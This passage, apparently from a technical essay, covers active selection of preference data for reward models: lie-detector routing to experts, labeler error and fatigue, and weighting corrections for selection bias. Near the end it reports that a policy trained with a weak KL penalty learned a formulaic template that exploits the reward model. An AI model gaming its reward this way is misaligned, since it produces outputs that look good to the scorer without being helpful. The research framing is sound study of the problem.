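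That result is less surprising given that every comparison in these experiments pairs a truthful response with a lie. Suppose the detector flags 99% of lies and 50% of truthful responses, and its errors on the two responses are independent. When it flags both, each is equally likely to win. When it flags only the lie, the truthful response wins 88% of the time. Overall, the truthful response wins about 69% of comparisons, so the labels still favor honesty.

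Most real comparisons would be between two truthful responses. If the detector mistakenly flags one of them, that response scores 2 lower than the other and loses 88% of the time, however good it is. This affects about 4% of such pairs if the false positive rate is 2%, and 42% if the rate is 30%. At the higher rate, the reward model would learn a lot about what triggers the detector and much less about which response is more helpful. Sending flagged responses to experts avoids this problem but requires extra labels.

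DolusChat cannot show how much damage such mistakes would do, because it has no measure of a response's quality apart from its honesty. Cundy and Gleave point out that judging quality is the main reason to keep cheap labelers. If honesty were all that mattered, a developer could train on the expert labels alone.

The simulated labelers are also more predictable than people. They are all fooled at the same rate, whatever the lie, and the experts stay just as accurate however many false alarms they review. The procedure sends each response to a labeler separately, whereas a real labeler would usually see both responses and might notice that they contradict each other, which could expose some lies that the detector misses. However, all the lies in DolusChat contradict information in the prompt, so an expert can check them by reading it. Experts would find it harder to judge a lie about something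 that only the model knows, a case Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test.

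## What hard work does to labelers

Methods that select hard examples give labelers a steady supply of difficult cases, which may make them slower, less accurate or more tired. Most experiments on these methods could not have detected such effects, because no one was labeling examples as the method selected them.

Shen et al., Lin et al. and Melikidze et al. used AI models instead of people as labelers, and the lie detector experiments used a formula. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used reward models and GPT-5 judges. Zhao and Jun used judgments that people had made years earlier, so a comparison's label would be the same whether it came first or after a thousand hard ones. Zhou and Biyik used crowd workers' stored judgments, but only in an extra test.

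Evidence is lacking even though active learning is used in practice. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language technology, 48 of 63 respondents had used active learning with human annotators in applied work.

A few experiments involved live labelers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged clips during training, and adversarial data collection depends on people working against a live model, but those studies mostly measured the resulting systems. In a user study reported in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), participants rated their mental effort at an average of 3.75 for the active method and 2.25 for a full ranking of the options. Participants also had to learn an unfamiliar way of setting limits on what they would accept, so the extra effort may have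 come from the interface rather than from harder questions. Most evidence about time, error and fatigue comes from other kinds of labeling.

### Time per comparison

People usually take longer over close decisions. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies to preference data. In this model, evidence about the two options builds up as a random walk that drifts toward the better one, and the drift is faster when the difference in value is larger. The person answers when the evidence reaches a threshold on either side. The resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a comparison's reward gap r also predicts its average decision time. In the simplest version, as a fraction of the time for an exact tie, this is:

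relative decision time = (2 / r) × tanh(r / 2)

A near-tie takes about 1.7 times as long to decide as a comparison with a gap of 3. Decision time falls to 92% of the near-tie level at a gap of 1 and to 60% at a gap of 3.

Decision time affects which comparisons yield the most information for the time labelers spend. In the earlier example with one feature, a label provided the most Fisher information at a gap of about 2.4. Information per second of decision time is highest at a gap of about 3, where the model predicts a 95% preference. Labelers also read both responses, which takes about as long for a near-tie as for a clear winner. With reading time included, the best gap lies between 2.4 and 3.

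In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that real response times also depend on the person and the complexity of the task, so a fast answer is a reliable sign of a strong preference mainly when compared with the same person's answers to similar questions. Their method learns from how response times rank within such comparable groups, as well as from the choices. With simulated response times, it matched standard training using 61–83% of the data, which suggests that recording response times could partly make up for slow answers.

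Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, studied how long people took to label data. In some tasks the time varied considerably between items and between annotators, and selection methods that ignored this could do no better than random selection. But active learning can save time even when some items are slow to label. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, estimated that it needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy at tagging words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text. They calculated these hours from a model of labeling time rather than timing each method directly.

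### Errors and disagreement

Close comparisons also tend to produce less reliable answers. In a test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. With samples this small, the difference could be chance, although the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a difference in the same direction. The researchers used only the strong preferences in their later tests.

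People also contradict themselves on clear-cut cases. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people scored text on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

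The errors did not cancel out. In one of the datasets, PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

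These ratings do not show fatigue, and no selection method chose the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters leads to a better reward model. But the results suggest that ordinary preference data contain many unstable judgments, and a method that selects examples with unpredictable labels is likely to collect more of them.

### What errors cost

If a labeler answers yes/no questions wrongly at random with probability e, each label carries at most 1 − H(e) bits of information, where H is the earlier entropy formula.

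| Error rate | Most information per label | Labels needed, relative to a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 6 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 25 |

If harder questions raise labelers' error rate from 5% to 20%, a developer needs about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same information. If each label also takes 1.5 times as long, the total labeling time rises almost fourfold.

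The three-day retest gives a rough estimate of error rates in real comparisons. If people err independently and at the same rate both times, the 73.9% agreement on strong preferences implies an error rate of about 15%, and the 58.6% agreement on slight preferences implies about 29%. At those rates, each label can carry at most 0.38 and 0.13 bits respectively, so one strong preference could carry as much information as three slight ones. The true error rates may be lower, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as disagreement.

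The calculation covers only random errors, not the shared mistakes that persuasive outputs can cause.

### Long sessions and long projects

There is little direct evidence that people get worse at labeling as they tire, though it seems obvious that they do. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) concludes that annotators show signs of fatigue after an hour, but it gives no data for this, and the study was not designed to measure fatigue. Ten people labeled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes with a new tool and 25 minutes with a spreadsheet. All ten completed more labels in the second task than in the first, which suggests that practice mattered more than fatigue over that period.

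Better evidence of decline comes from a longer project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Tweet length made almost no difference. The students also sped up, but mostly before agreement fell.

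The researchers measured runs of identical labels to check whether the students had stopped thinking about each tweet. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear upward trend for two of the three students. This is weak evidence of inattention, because randomly ordered tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels would produce average runs of about 1.6. A small change in the mix of tweets could explain much of the increase.

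Agreement was most closely related to timing. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within the same minute and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework led the students to spread out their later batches. Students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking, so the high early agreement may partly reflect shared answers. Neither explanation requires fatigue, and three students are too few to separate the causes.

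### When bad responses become common

Selection also changes how often labelers see a bad response. In the earlier example with 10,000 responses, 1% were lies, but lies made up 31% of the responses that the better detector sent to experts.

Experts may notice lies more easily when lies are more common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

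The share of bad items can change what people count as bad. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether research proposals were unethical. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

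Rarity made people miss targets in one study and see too many in the other. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. When targets were rare, people became less willing to call a doubtful item a target if they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more willing if they weren't.

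Labelers who judge open-ended responses seldom learn whether they were right, so their standards may shift as participants' standards did in Levari and colleagues' study. If the effect also works in reverse, an expert who moves from ordinary responses to ones that contain many lies may start to accept borderline lies. The labels from before and after the change would then follow different standards, but the reward model would be trained on them as if they were equivalent. The risk is greatest for yes/no verdicts and harm ratings. Comparisons depend less on a remembered standard because the labeler sees both responses.

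### Distressing content

Searches for harmful failures expose labelers to more violent, hateful or abusive text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged strain changes which responses people prefer. Their paper gives five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results from that study.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a bias caused by strain on labelers could survive averaging. Suppose rested labelers prefer a measured reply to an instantly comforting one 70% of the time, while strained labelers do so only 40% of the time. If half the labels come from each group, the reward model learns a 55% preference for the measured reply, and hiring more people under the same conditions would not change that. They propose checking trained models for one possible sign of this bias, a habit of offering strong emotional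 validation very early in a response.

Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is less about people who compare responses. Strain could affect comparisons if the same workers do both kinds of task, or if the responses they compare contain disturbing text. Either would be hard to check in existing datasets, which seldom record what labelers had seen earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

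### Asking questions that people can answer

One remedy is to account for the labeler's uncertainty when choosing questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) does this for robots that learn from human preferences. It scores questions by a form of information gain, which favors those whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person is predicted to find easy. In simulations and a user study, this produced easier questions and faster learning.

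*Beyond Labels* (2026) divides the information expected from an answer by the time the answer takes. To estimate that time, the researchers timed people as they either picked out and labeled the most positive word in a list or ranked and labeled the whole list. Each extra word added more time to the ranking task than to the single choice. A full ranking provides more information than a single choice, but its advantage per minute shrinks as the list gets longer.

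These methods depend on an accurate model of the labeler. In the Python example, a person who ran one quick test would have answered confidently but wrongly, and a score based on predicted confidence would rate the question as easy.

### Letting labelers say "unsure"

An "unsure" option can help even when the questions stay hard. Suppose a labeler knows the answer to 60% of comparisons and guesses on the rest. Half the guesses are wrong, so the overall error rate is 20%, and each label carries at most 0.28 bits. If the labeler chooses "unsure" instead of guessing, the remaining labels are all correct, and the average rises to 0.6 bits per comparison.

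The gain depends on people knowing when they are guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers, which suggests that many people had been answering without a real opinion. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), on choosing vibration patterns for individual users, describes a graded alternative in which users rate their confidence in each comparison and the system relies less on the comparisons they are less sure of. Rating confidence takes extra effort, though, and people may misjudge their own certainty.

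Developers should keep the "unsure" answers even if they do not train the reward model on them. These answers show which kinds of comparison have very uncertain labels, so the selection method can avoid similar comparisons.

### Checks, breaks and second opinions

A developer can check whether hard work is affecting labelers by showing them some comparisons twice without telling them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including repeated items, even if only a few, because most preference datasets have none. With 100 repeats and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the check would reveal a collapse in quality but not a gradual decline. The developer can also compare agreement on repeats late in a session with agreement on repeats early in it, as long as labelers don't just remember their first answers.

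A labeler who makes the same mistake both times will pass this check. Items with known answers can catch such mistakes, but only if they are difficult enough. Ghafouri and colleagues still found inconsistency among people who had passed attention checks. For code, a known-answer item could be a plausible program that fails a thorough set of tests. Producing difficult items in other areas takes expert time.

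Mixing in easy or ordinary items might give labelers some relief and keep their standards steadier, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the studies of changing prevalence. It also requires more labels. Adding 288 random responses to the 288 flagged ones in the earlier example would lower the share of lies from 31% to about 16%, but it would double the experts' work. If a developer already collects labels on a random slice, meaning items drawn at random from ordinary traffic, the same people can label those items and the hard ones in mixed order.

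The evidence does not support any particular limit on session length. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that assigns work based partly on annotators' mood and fatigue, but it was tested on simulated annotators whose fatigue rose after preset numbers of labels, so the tests cannot show when real people tire. A developer could set a limit by checking when agreement on hidden repeats starts to fall.

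Some direct evidence supports using better tools. Henley and Piorkowski's tool displayed the labeling rules beside the text and blocked invalid labels. Participants reported less mental effort than with a spreadsheet and labeled about as many items.

Rotating people away from harmful content reduces each person's exposure, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that it could also carry strain into other tasks. An AI model could label some of the worst material instead. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on labeling hate speech in TikTok data, notes that the quality of a model's labels depends on the task and the wording of the prompt, so people still need to check a sample.

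Collecting several labels per comparison reduces random errors, but doing so by default is an inefficient use of labels. With a 20% error rate, the majority of three independent labels is wrong about 10% of the time and carries at most 0.52 bits of information, while single labels on three different comparisons could carry 0.83 bits in total. Asking for a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same majorities with an average of about 2.3 labels per comparison instead of 3.

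Developers can use second opinions more efficiently by saving them for answers that are likely to be wrong or would do the most damage if they were. Candidates include slow or unsure answers and labels that contradict a confident reward model, since those labels will change the model a lot. But if developers recheck only the contradictions, they will correct errors that conflict with the model's predictions and leave errors that agree with them. They should therefore also recheck a random sample of the labels that match its predictions.

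## Measuring and correcting the skew in selected data

Selection skews labeled data even when every label is correct. When Melikidze and colleagues picked pairs of responses at random, their AI judge rated the responses 4.04 out of 5 on average. DRTS, which pairs a strong response with a weak one, lowered that average to 3.36, and DTS, which looks for two strong responses, raised it to 4.72. The prompts and the 30 models were the same each time.

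A developer who treats selected data as representative of ordinary traffic may misjudge how often the system fails, rely on probabilities that hold only for the selected cases, or train a new model on examples that mainly suited the old one. The remedies differ, but they all require a random sample of ordinary traffic.

### Estimating the failure rate

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs. A selection method marks 200 of them as hard, and 40% of these contain errors. The other 9,800 are ordinary, and 2% of these contain errors. The true error rate is therefore 2.76%. The developer labels all the hard outputs and a random 5% of the ordinary ones.

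| Group | Outputs | Chance of a label | Labels | Errors found, on average | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 100% | 200 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 5% | 490 | 9.8 | 20 | 196 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 690 | 89.8 | | 276 |

Dividing 89.8 errors by 690 labels suggests an error rate of 13%, almost five times the true one. The mistake is to count every label equally, when each labeled ordinary output stands for 20 outputs and each hard one only for itself. Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability corrects this:

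estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over labeled outputs of yᵢ / πᵢ

N is the number of outputs, yᵢ is 1 if output i contains an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that output i is labeled. An output with a 5% chance of being labeled counts 20 times if it is labeled and zero times if it is not, so on average it counts once.

Any single sample can still be off. It might contain five ordinary errors, or 15, and each counts 20 times. If the developer draws each output independently, the standard error is:

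√(sum over all outputs of yᵢ × (1/πᵢ − 1)) / N

The hard outputs add nothing to this sum because they all get labels. The 196 ordinary errors add 19 each, which gives a standard error of 0.61 percentage points, so most estimates will fall between about 1.6% and 4.0%.

A random sample of 690 outputs would have been just as precise. Hard outputs may be the most useful ones to label for training, but labeling all of them did not help measure the overall error rate, because 71% of the errors are in ordinary outputs. The best split for measuring that rate, about 46 hard outputs and 644 ordinary ones, would reduce the standard error only to about 0.54 points.

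### Small probabilities and zeros

The correction becomes unreliable when some outputs have very little chance of selection. Suppose an overconfident model gives 1,000 of the ordinary outputs a 0.1% chance each, and 20 of them contain errors. There is a 98% chance that none of those 20 gets a label, which makes the estimate 0.2 points too low. If one does get a label, it counts as 1,000 errors and adds 10 points to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average across repeated samples, but a developer who has only one sample can't rely on that average.

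Weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of being selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate then falls short by exactly the number of failures among those items divided by the size of the pool. If the developer labels only the 200 hard outputs, the weighted estimate is 0.8%, which omits the 1.96 percentage points from ordinary outputs.

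Many selection methods create this problem because they take the highest-scoring candidates and give the rest no chance of being selected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either drawing items at random with probabilities that rise with the selection score, or picking uniformly at random a small fraction of the time and otherwise following the method's choice. DRTS already involves random draws, so a developer could estimate its selection probabilities by repeating the draws many times, although many of the probabilities would be tiny. DeltaUCB always makes the same choice from the same scores, so a developer cannot correct its data without adding some random picks.

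The developer also has to record each probability at the time of selection. After the next round of training, the model that produced it no longer exists unless someone saved a copy.

### Picking items one at a time

In the example, every output had a fixed chance of selection. Active learning usually picks items one at a time without repeats, so the probabilities change with every pick. Dividing each loss by its current probability and averaging the results gives the wrong answer, because items already chosen cannot be chosen again.

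Farquhar and colleagues derive weights that allow for this. Suppose the method picks M items from a pool of N, and the m-th item had probability qₘ when its turn came. Their preferred estimator, LURE, averages the losses on the labeled items after multiplying each by this weight:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

At the m-th pick, N − m + 1 items remain. If the choice is uniform, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), the last parenthesis is zero and the weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, an item picked with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of about ½, and one picked with half the uniform probability gets about 2. If every item in the pool is eventually labeled, all the weights are 1.

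Their simpler estimator, PURE, is also right on average but gives too much weight to early picks. For 50 items drawn uniformly from a pool of 100, it weights the first by 1.49 and the last by 0.51, although only their order distinguishes them. These uneven weights add noise that LURE avoids.

Correcting the bias can leave an estimate no noisier. If the selection probabilities were exactly proportional to the losses, LURE would give the pool's average loss after a single label. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a method that often picks high-loss items gets part of this benefit. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the researchers used a randomized version of BALD. The unweighted average overstated the loss because the method tended to pick hard images, and weighting removed this bias without adding noise.

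Using the same weights in training improved a linear regression but made neural networks with about 80,000 parameters slightly worse. The regression improved because a straight line cannot fit a few unusual points without moving away from the typical ones. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its loss look too low. A training set full of hard examples makes the loss look too high, so the two errors partly cancel, and removing only one of them can therefore make the network worse.

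Reward models are thousands of times larger, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests using the weights to measure a model rather than to train it. The measurement also needs labels that were not used in training, because the weights correct only for selection. Even with perfect weights, a model's results on its own training examples would overstate its performance.

### Using predictions to reduce noise

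A model that can partly predict the failures makes the estimate more precise. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a prediction fᵢ for every output and spend labels on correcting the predictions:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over all outputs of [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ]

Here ξᵢ is 1 if output i gets a label and 0 otherwise. The large weight multiplies only the prediction's mistakes, yᵢ − fᵢ. If a model correctly predicts half of the 196 ordinary errors and raises no false alarms, the standard error falls from 0.61 to 0.43 percentage points with the same 690 labels. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, because the labels cancel their mistakes on average.

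The ideal rule selects each item with a probability proportional to the expected size of the prediction error. That size has to be estimated, and a model's estimated uncertainty can be close to zero for an item it gets badly wrong. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling. In a half-and-half mixture, every item keeps at least half the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling alone, so its weight can be at most twice as large.

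They tested the method on surveys, census records and proteins. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 US election, the method needed about 85% fewer labels than a plain random sample with the same precision. Most of that saving came from the predictions, because a random sample combined with the same predictions needed only about a third more labels than their method. Selection mattered more in the census analysis, where the method needed over 60% fewer labels than random sampling with the same predictions.

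The method also depends on a reasonable starting model. When the starting model was trained on only ten survey answers, selecting by uncertainty did worse than random selection. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers solved the problem, and selection then reduced the number of labels needed for the Biden estimate by about 30%.

Later work has concentrated on this weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and moves the selection rule toward uniform sampling when they are poor. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smooth rule that turns noisy uncertainty scores into selection probabilities, choosing the rule that minimizes the estimate's variance. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*,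 extend the approach to quantities defined on groups of two or more items, such as the average difference between two items drawn at random.

### Probabilities learned from flagged responses

Selection can also distort what a model learns about the probability of deception. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses with 100 lies, the lie detector flags 90% of lies and 2% of truthful responses. Before flagging, the odds that a response is a lie are 1 to 99. Among the flagged responses, they are 90 to 198, 45 times higher. The factor of 45 is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, 0.9/0.02.

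Suppose a developer uses the experts' labels on flagged responses to train a second classifier, then applies it to all traffic. Its probabilities will reflect a stream in which almost a third of responses are lies. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

odds in ordinary traffic = odds learned from flagged responses × (false positive rate / true positive rate)

| Probability the classifier learned | Probability in ordinary traffic |
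|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 98% | 52% |

Without the correction, a filter that blocked everything rated above 50% would stop many truthful responses. Among responses rated close to 50%, it would block about 45 truthful ones for every lie.

The correction assumes that, given whether a response is a lie, the chance of a flag does not depend on anything else the second classifier uses. This is unlikely to hold for detectors. If this one flagged 10% of truthful answers to medical questions, the right factor for those questions would be 9 instead of 45, and a learned 50% probability of a lie would correspond to a true probability of 10%.

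No correction is needed if the second classifier's inputs include the detector's score. Responses with the same inputs are then either all flagged or all unflagged, so the flag adds no information, and dividing the odds by 45 would make the classifier's estimates far too low. Most real classifiers probably fall between the two cases, since their inputs capture some of what the detector responds to but not all of it.

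The same reasoning applies to uncertainty sampling. It selects comparisons using only the prompt and the two responses, which are also the reward model's inputs, so it does not change the correct probability for any particular comparison. It does change how many examples of each kind the model is trained on, and the model may still be badly calibrated on kinds that are rare in its training data.

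A developer can check the classifier's calibration without knowing how far the assumption holds. They can group randomly sampled responses by the classifier's prediction, then compare each group's prediction with the share of its responses that are lies. Because lies are rare, it will take many samples to fill the groups with high predictions.

### Reusing the data with a new model

Labeled data often stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested what happens when a different model is trained on that data. They used four text classification tasks, such as telling positive movie reviews from negative ones, and three kinds of model: a support vector machine and two types of neural network that predate today's language models. They used each model to select a training set, then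 trained every model on every set. They compared the results with those from random training sets of the same size, averaging over ten runs.

Models beat the random baseline in 60.9% of cases when they trained on data they had chosen themselves, but in only 37.5% when they trained on data another model had chosen. Most differences in accuracy were a point or two, but some were much larger. On customer reviews, one network's accuracy was 74.1% after training on random data and 65.2% after training on data chosen by a committee of networks of the other type.

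Results also varied by task. For recognizing names of people, places and organizations in text, selected data consistently beat random data, even when a different model was trained on it. But *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that on one of the same name-recognition datasets, BERT and ELECTRA could not stand in for each other when choosing data, even though they are similar in size and ability.

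Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test on text classification with BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. They collected 1,500 labels, 50 at a time, and compared accuracy over the whole run with accuracy under random selection.

| | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, whole run | 25 of 36 | 9 | 2 |
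| New model, whole run | 40 of 72 | 15 | 17 |
| Same model, after 500 labels | 33 of 36 | 2 | 1 |
| New model, after 500 labels | 56 of 72 | 11 | 5 |

Selected data was less effective for training a different model from the one that selected it, but it usually still helped, especially once there were more than a few hundred labels. Over the whole run, uncertainty sampling made the new model worse than random sampling did in 11 of 24 cases. BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and varied, did so in only two. Jelenić and colleagues found that data transferred better when the two models would have picked similar examples in a similar order, though the correlation was modest. They suspect that pure uncertainty sampling draws from one small region of difficult examples at a time, and that which region comes first depends on the model.

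Results on preference data are scarcer. Melikidze and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter reward model from one family to estimate uncertainty, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model from another family on the comparisons. Despite this mismatch, DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better than random selection for policies trained with DPO. The study did not test using the same model for both steps, so it does not show how much using different models reduced performance.

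The two successful rules select pairs with a wide gap in quality, which different models may largely agree on. InfoMax relies more directly on one ensemble's uncertainty, and it did worse than random selection for policies. For reward models, its advantage over random selection was slightly below the researchers' 0.02 threshold for significance. Poor transfer could have contributed to that result, but so could the small quality gaps in InfoMax's pairs.

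*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters to learn how much weight each training example should get, and finds that the weights also work for a reward model with 1.5 billion. The examples already have labels, so the experiment does not test whether a small model can choose which comparisons to label for a larger one.

In the ActiveDPO experiment, two versions of Gemma did best on different datasets, which suggests the opposite. Until someone runs Lowell and colleagues' test on human preference data, a developer who expects to change models has good reason to include some randomly chosen comparisons. Methods that select for variety as well as uncertainty are probably safer than those that select for uncertainty alone.

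### How large the random slice should be

Drawing some outputs at random for labeling gives every output some chance of a label, which keeps the weights finite. If 69 of 690 labels go to outputs drawn at random from 10,000, every output has at least a 0.69% chance of being labeled, and no weight can exceed 145. If half the labels go to randomly drawn outputs, the largest possible weight is 29. A small random share therefore removes the bias but may leave a lot of noise.

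Developers can also use the slice to check what a detector missed. Suppose experts check 300 random unflagged responses and find no lies. If 1% of unflagged responses were lies, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, if experts find no lies, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses checked.

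| Random items checked | Upper bound if no lies turn up | Upper bound if one does | Chance of finding none if 1 in 1,000 is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 5% |

If an audit of 300 unflagged responses finds no lies, the upper bound on the rate of missed lies is still 1%. In the lie detector example, the detector caught 90 lies and missed ten among the 9,712 unflagged responses. A 1% rate would allow for 97 missed lies, so the audit could not distinguish this detector from one that catches fewer than half of all lies. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels, more than ten times the 288 that the flagged responses required.

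These bounds depend on the number of items checked and very little on the volume of traffic, provided it is much larger than the sample. A fixed percentage, such as 5% of the labeling budget, may therefore be far too little for a small project and more than enough for a large one. Measuring an ordinary failure rate takes fewer labels than ruling out a very rare one. For the system with a 2.76% error rate, about 1,000 random labels would give a margin of error of one percentage point.

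The audit also needs expert labelers, and even they may miss some lies. If they missed 30%, as people did with rare tools in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiment, an audit of 300 that found no lies would support a bound of about 1.4%, not 1%.

Labels on randomly chosen examples can also serve as a baseline for checking whether selection is working. But Lowell and colleagues warn that a reliable comparison takes a fairly large random sample, which uses up some of the labels that selection was supposed to save. A method that beats the baseline early on also may not stay ahead later.

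### Why test sets need random sampling

Test sets built from selected cases can mislead even when they are used only to compare two models. Suppose an older and a newer reward model are each right on 80% of ordinary comparisons, and their mistakes are independent. A developer collects the comparisons that the older model got wrong and uses them as a test. The older model scores 0% and the newer one 80%, although they are equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. A test made of cases the older model was unsure about would usually favor the newer model too, though by less.

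The simplest safeguard is to draw the test set uniformly from ordinary traffic and keep it out of training. All comparisons with the same prompt should go in the same set, either training or test. The developer can also sample test examples with unequal probabilities, provided those probabilities are known, none is zero, and the results are weighted accordingly. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their weights for testing because no training takes place, so there is no overfitting for the selection bias to cancel.

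Weights can make selected data match the pool, but they don't correct for differences between the pool and real use. For example, a random sample of Melikidze and colleagues' responses would represent 30 models of very different sizes, while a product's users see output from only one or a few. Real use also changes as people ask new questions and each round of training changes the policy's answers. A test set drawn before the last round may therefore test a reward model on responses the policy no longer produces.

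## Reward models that fail on ordinary cases

A reward model can be accurate on difficult comparisons and still misjudge easy ones. Selection methods choose comparisons where the answer is in doubt, so they may leave out obvious ones, such as a clear paragraph against a jumble of words. If labelers never see such comparisons, nothing in the training data teaches the reward model to prefer the paragraph.

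### A quality that never varies

Suppose people judge a response by its coherence and its truthfulness, each measured from 0 to 1:

r = a × coherence + b × truthfulness

Suppose the reward gap between two responses is a times their difference in coherence plus b times their difference in truthfulness. If a method that looks for subtle lies picks only pairs of equally coherent responses, the first term is zero in every pair. The Bradley–Terry loss then doesn't depend on a, so the labels carry no Fisher information about a, however many the developer collects. Training finds the right value of b, but the loss provides no gradient to move a from its initial value.

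Suppose people's preferences correspond to a = 3 and b = 1, but the reward model ends up with a = 0 and b = 1.

| Response | Coherence | Truthfulness | Score with people's weights | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer with a small mistake | 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Jumble of correct facts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People would choose the clear answer about 95% of the time, while the reward model slightly favors the jumbled one. On new pairs chosen by the same method, it would do as well as a reward model with the right value of a, so a test set of selected cases would not reveal the problem. The problem starts to matter when a policy trains on the scores, because they don't penalize incoherence and the policy can give up all its coherence for a tiny gain in truthfulness. The penalty for moving away from the starting model protects against this somewhat, because the starting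 model writes coherently.

Real reward models start from language models that already represent the difference between sense and nonsense, so a is unlikely to be exactly zero. But its value depends on the starting model, and the labels do not correct it.

### Adding junk examples

The lie detector experiments by Cundy and Gleave had this structure, because both responses in each pair were fluent. To stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, the researchers added a few hundred junk examples to the reward model's training data, such as random tokens (words or pieces of words) and truncated responses, and gave them a score of −5. A truthful response scores 1, so with a gap of 6 it should beat junk 99.8% of the time. This remedy takes little effort because no labeler has to judge the junk.

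Training a reward model on examples of junk covers only the kinds of junk that a developer thinks of. When Cundy and Gleave made the penalty for moving away from the starting model very weak, the policy learned a template. Every response opened with a note about responding with caution and the words "Initial reports suggest", followed by short phrases that fitted the prompt. These responses were unlike the junk in the training data, which was random or truncated. With the usual, stronger penalty, the responses were much more varied and fluent, so the penalty probably did much to keep them normal.

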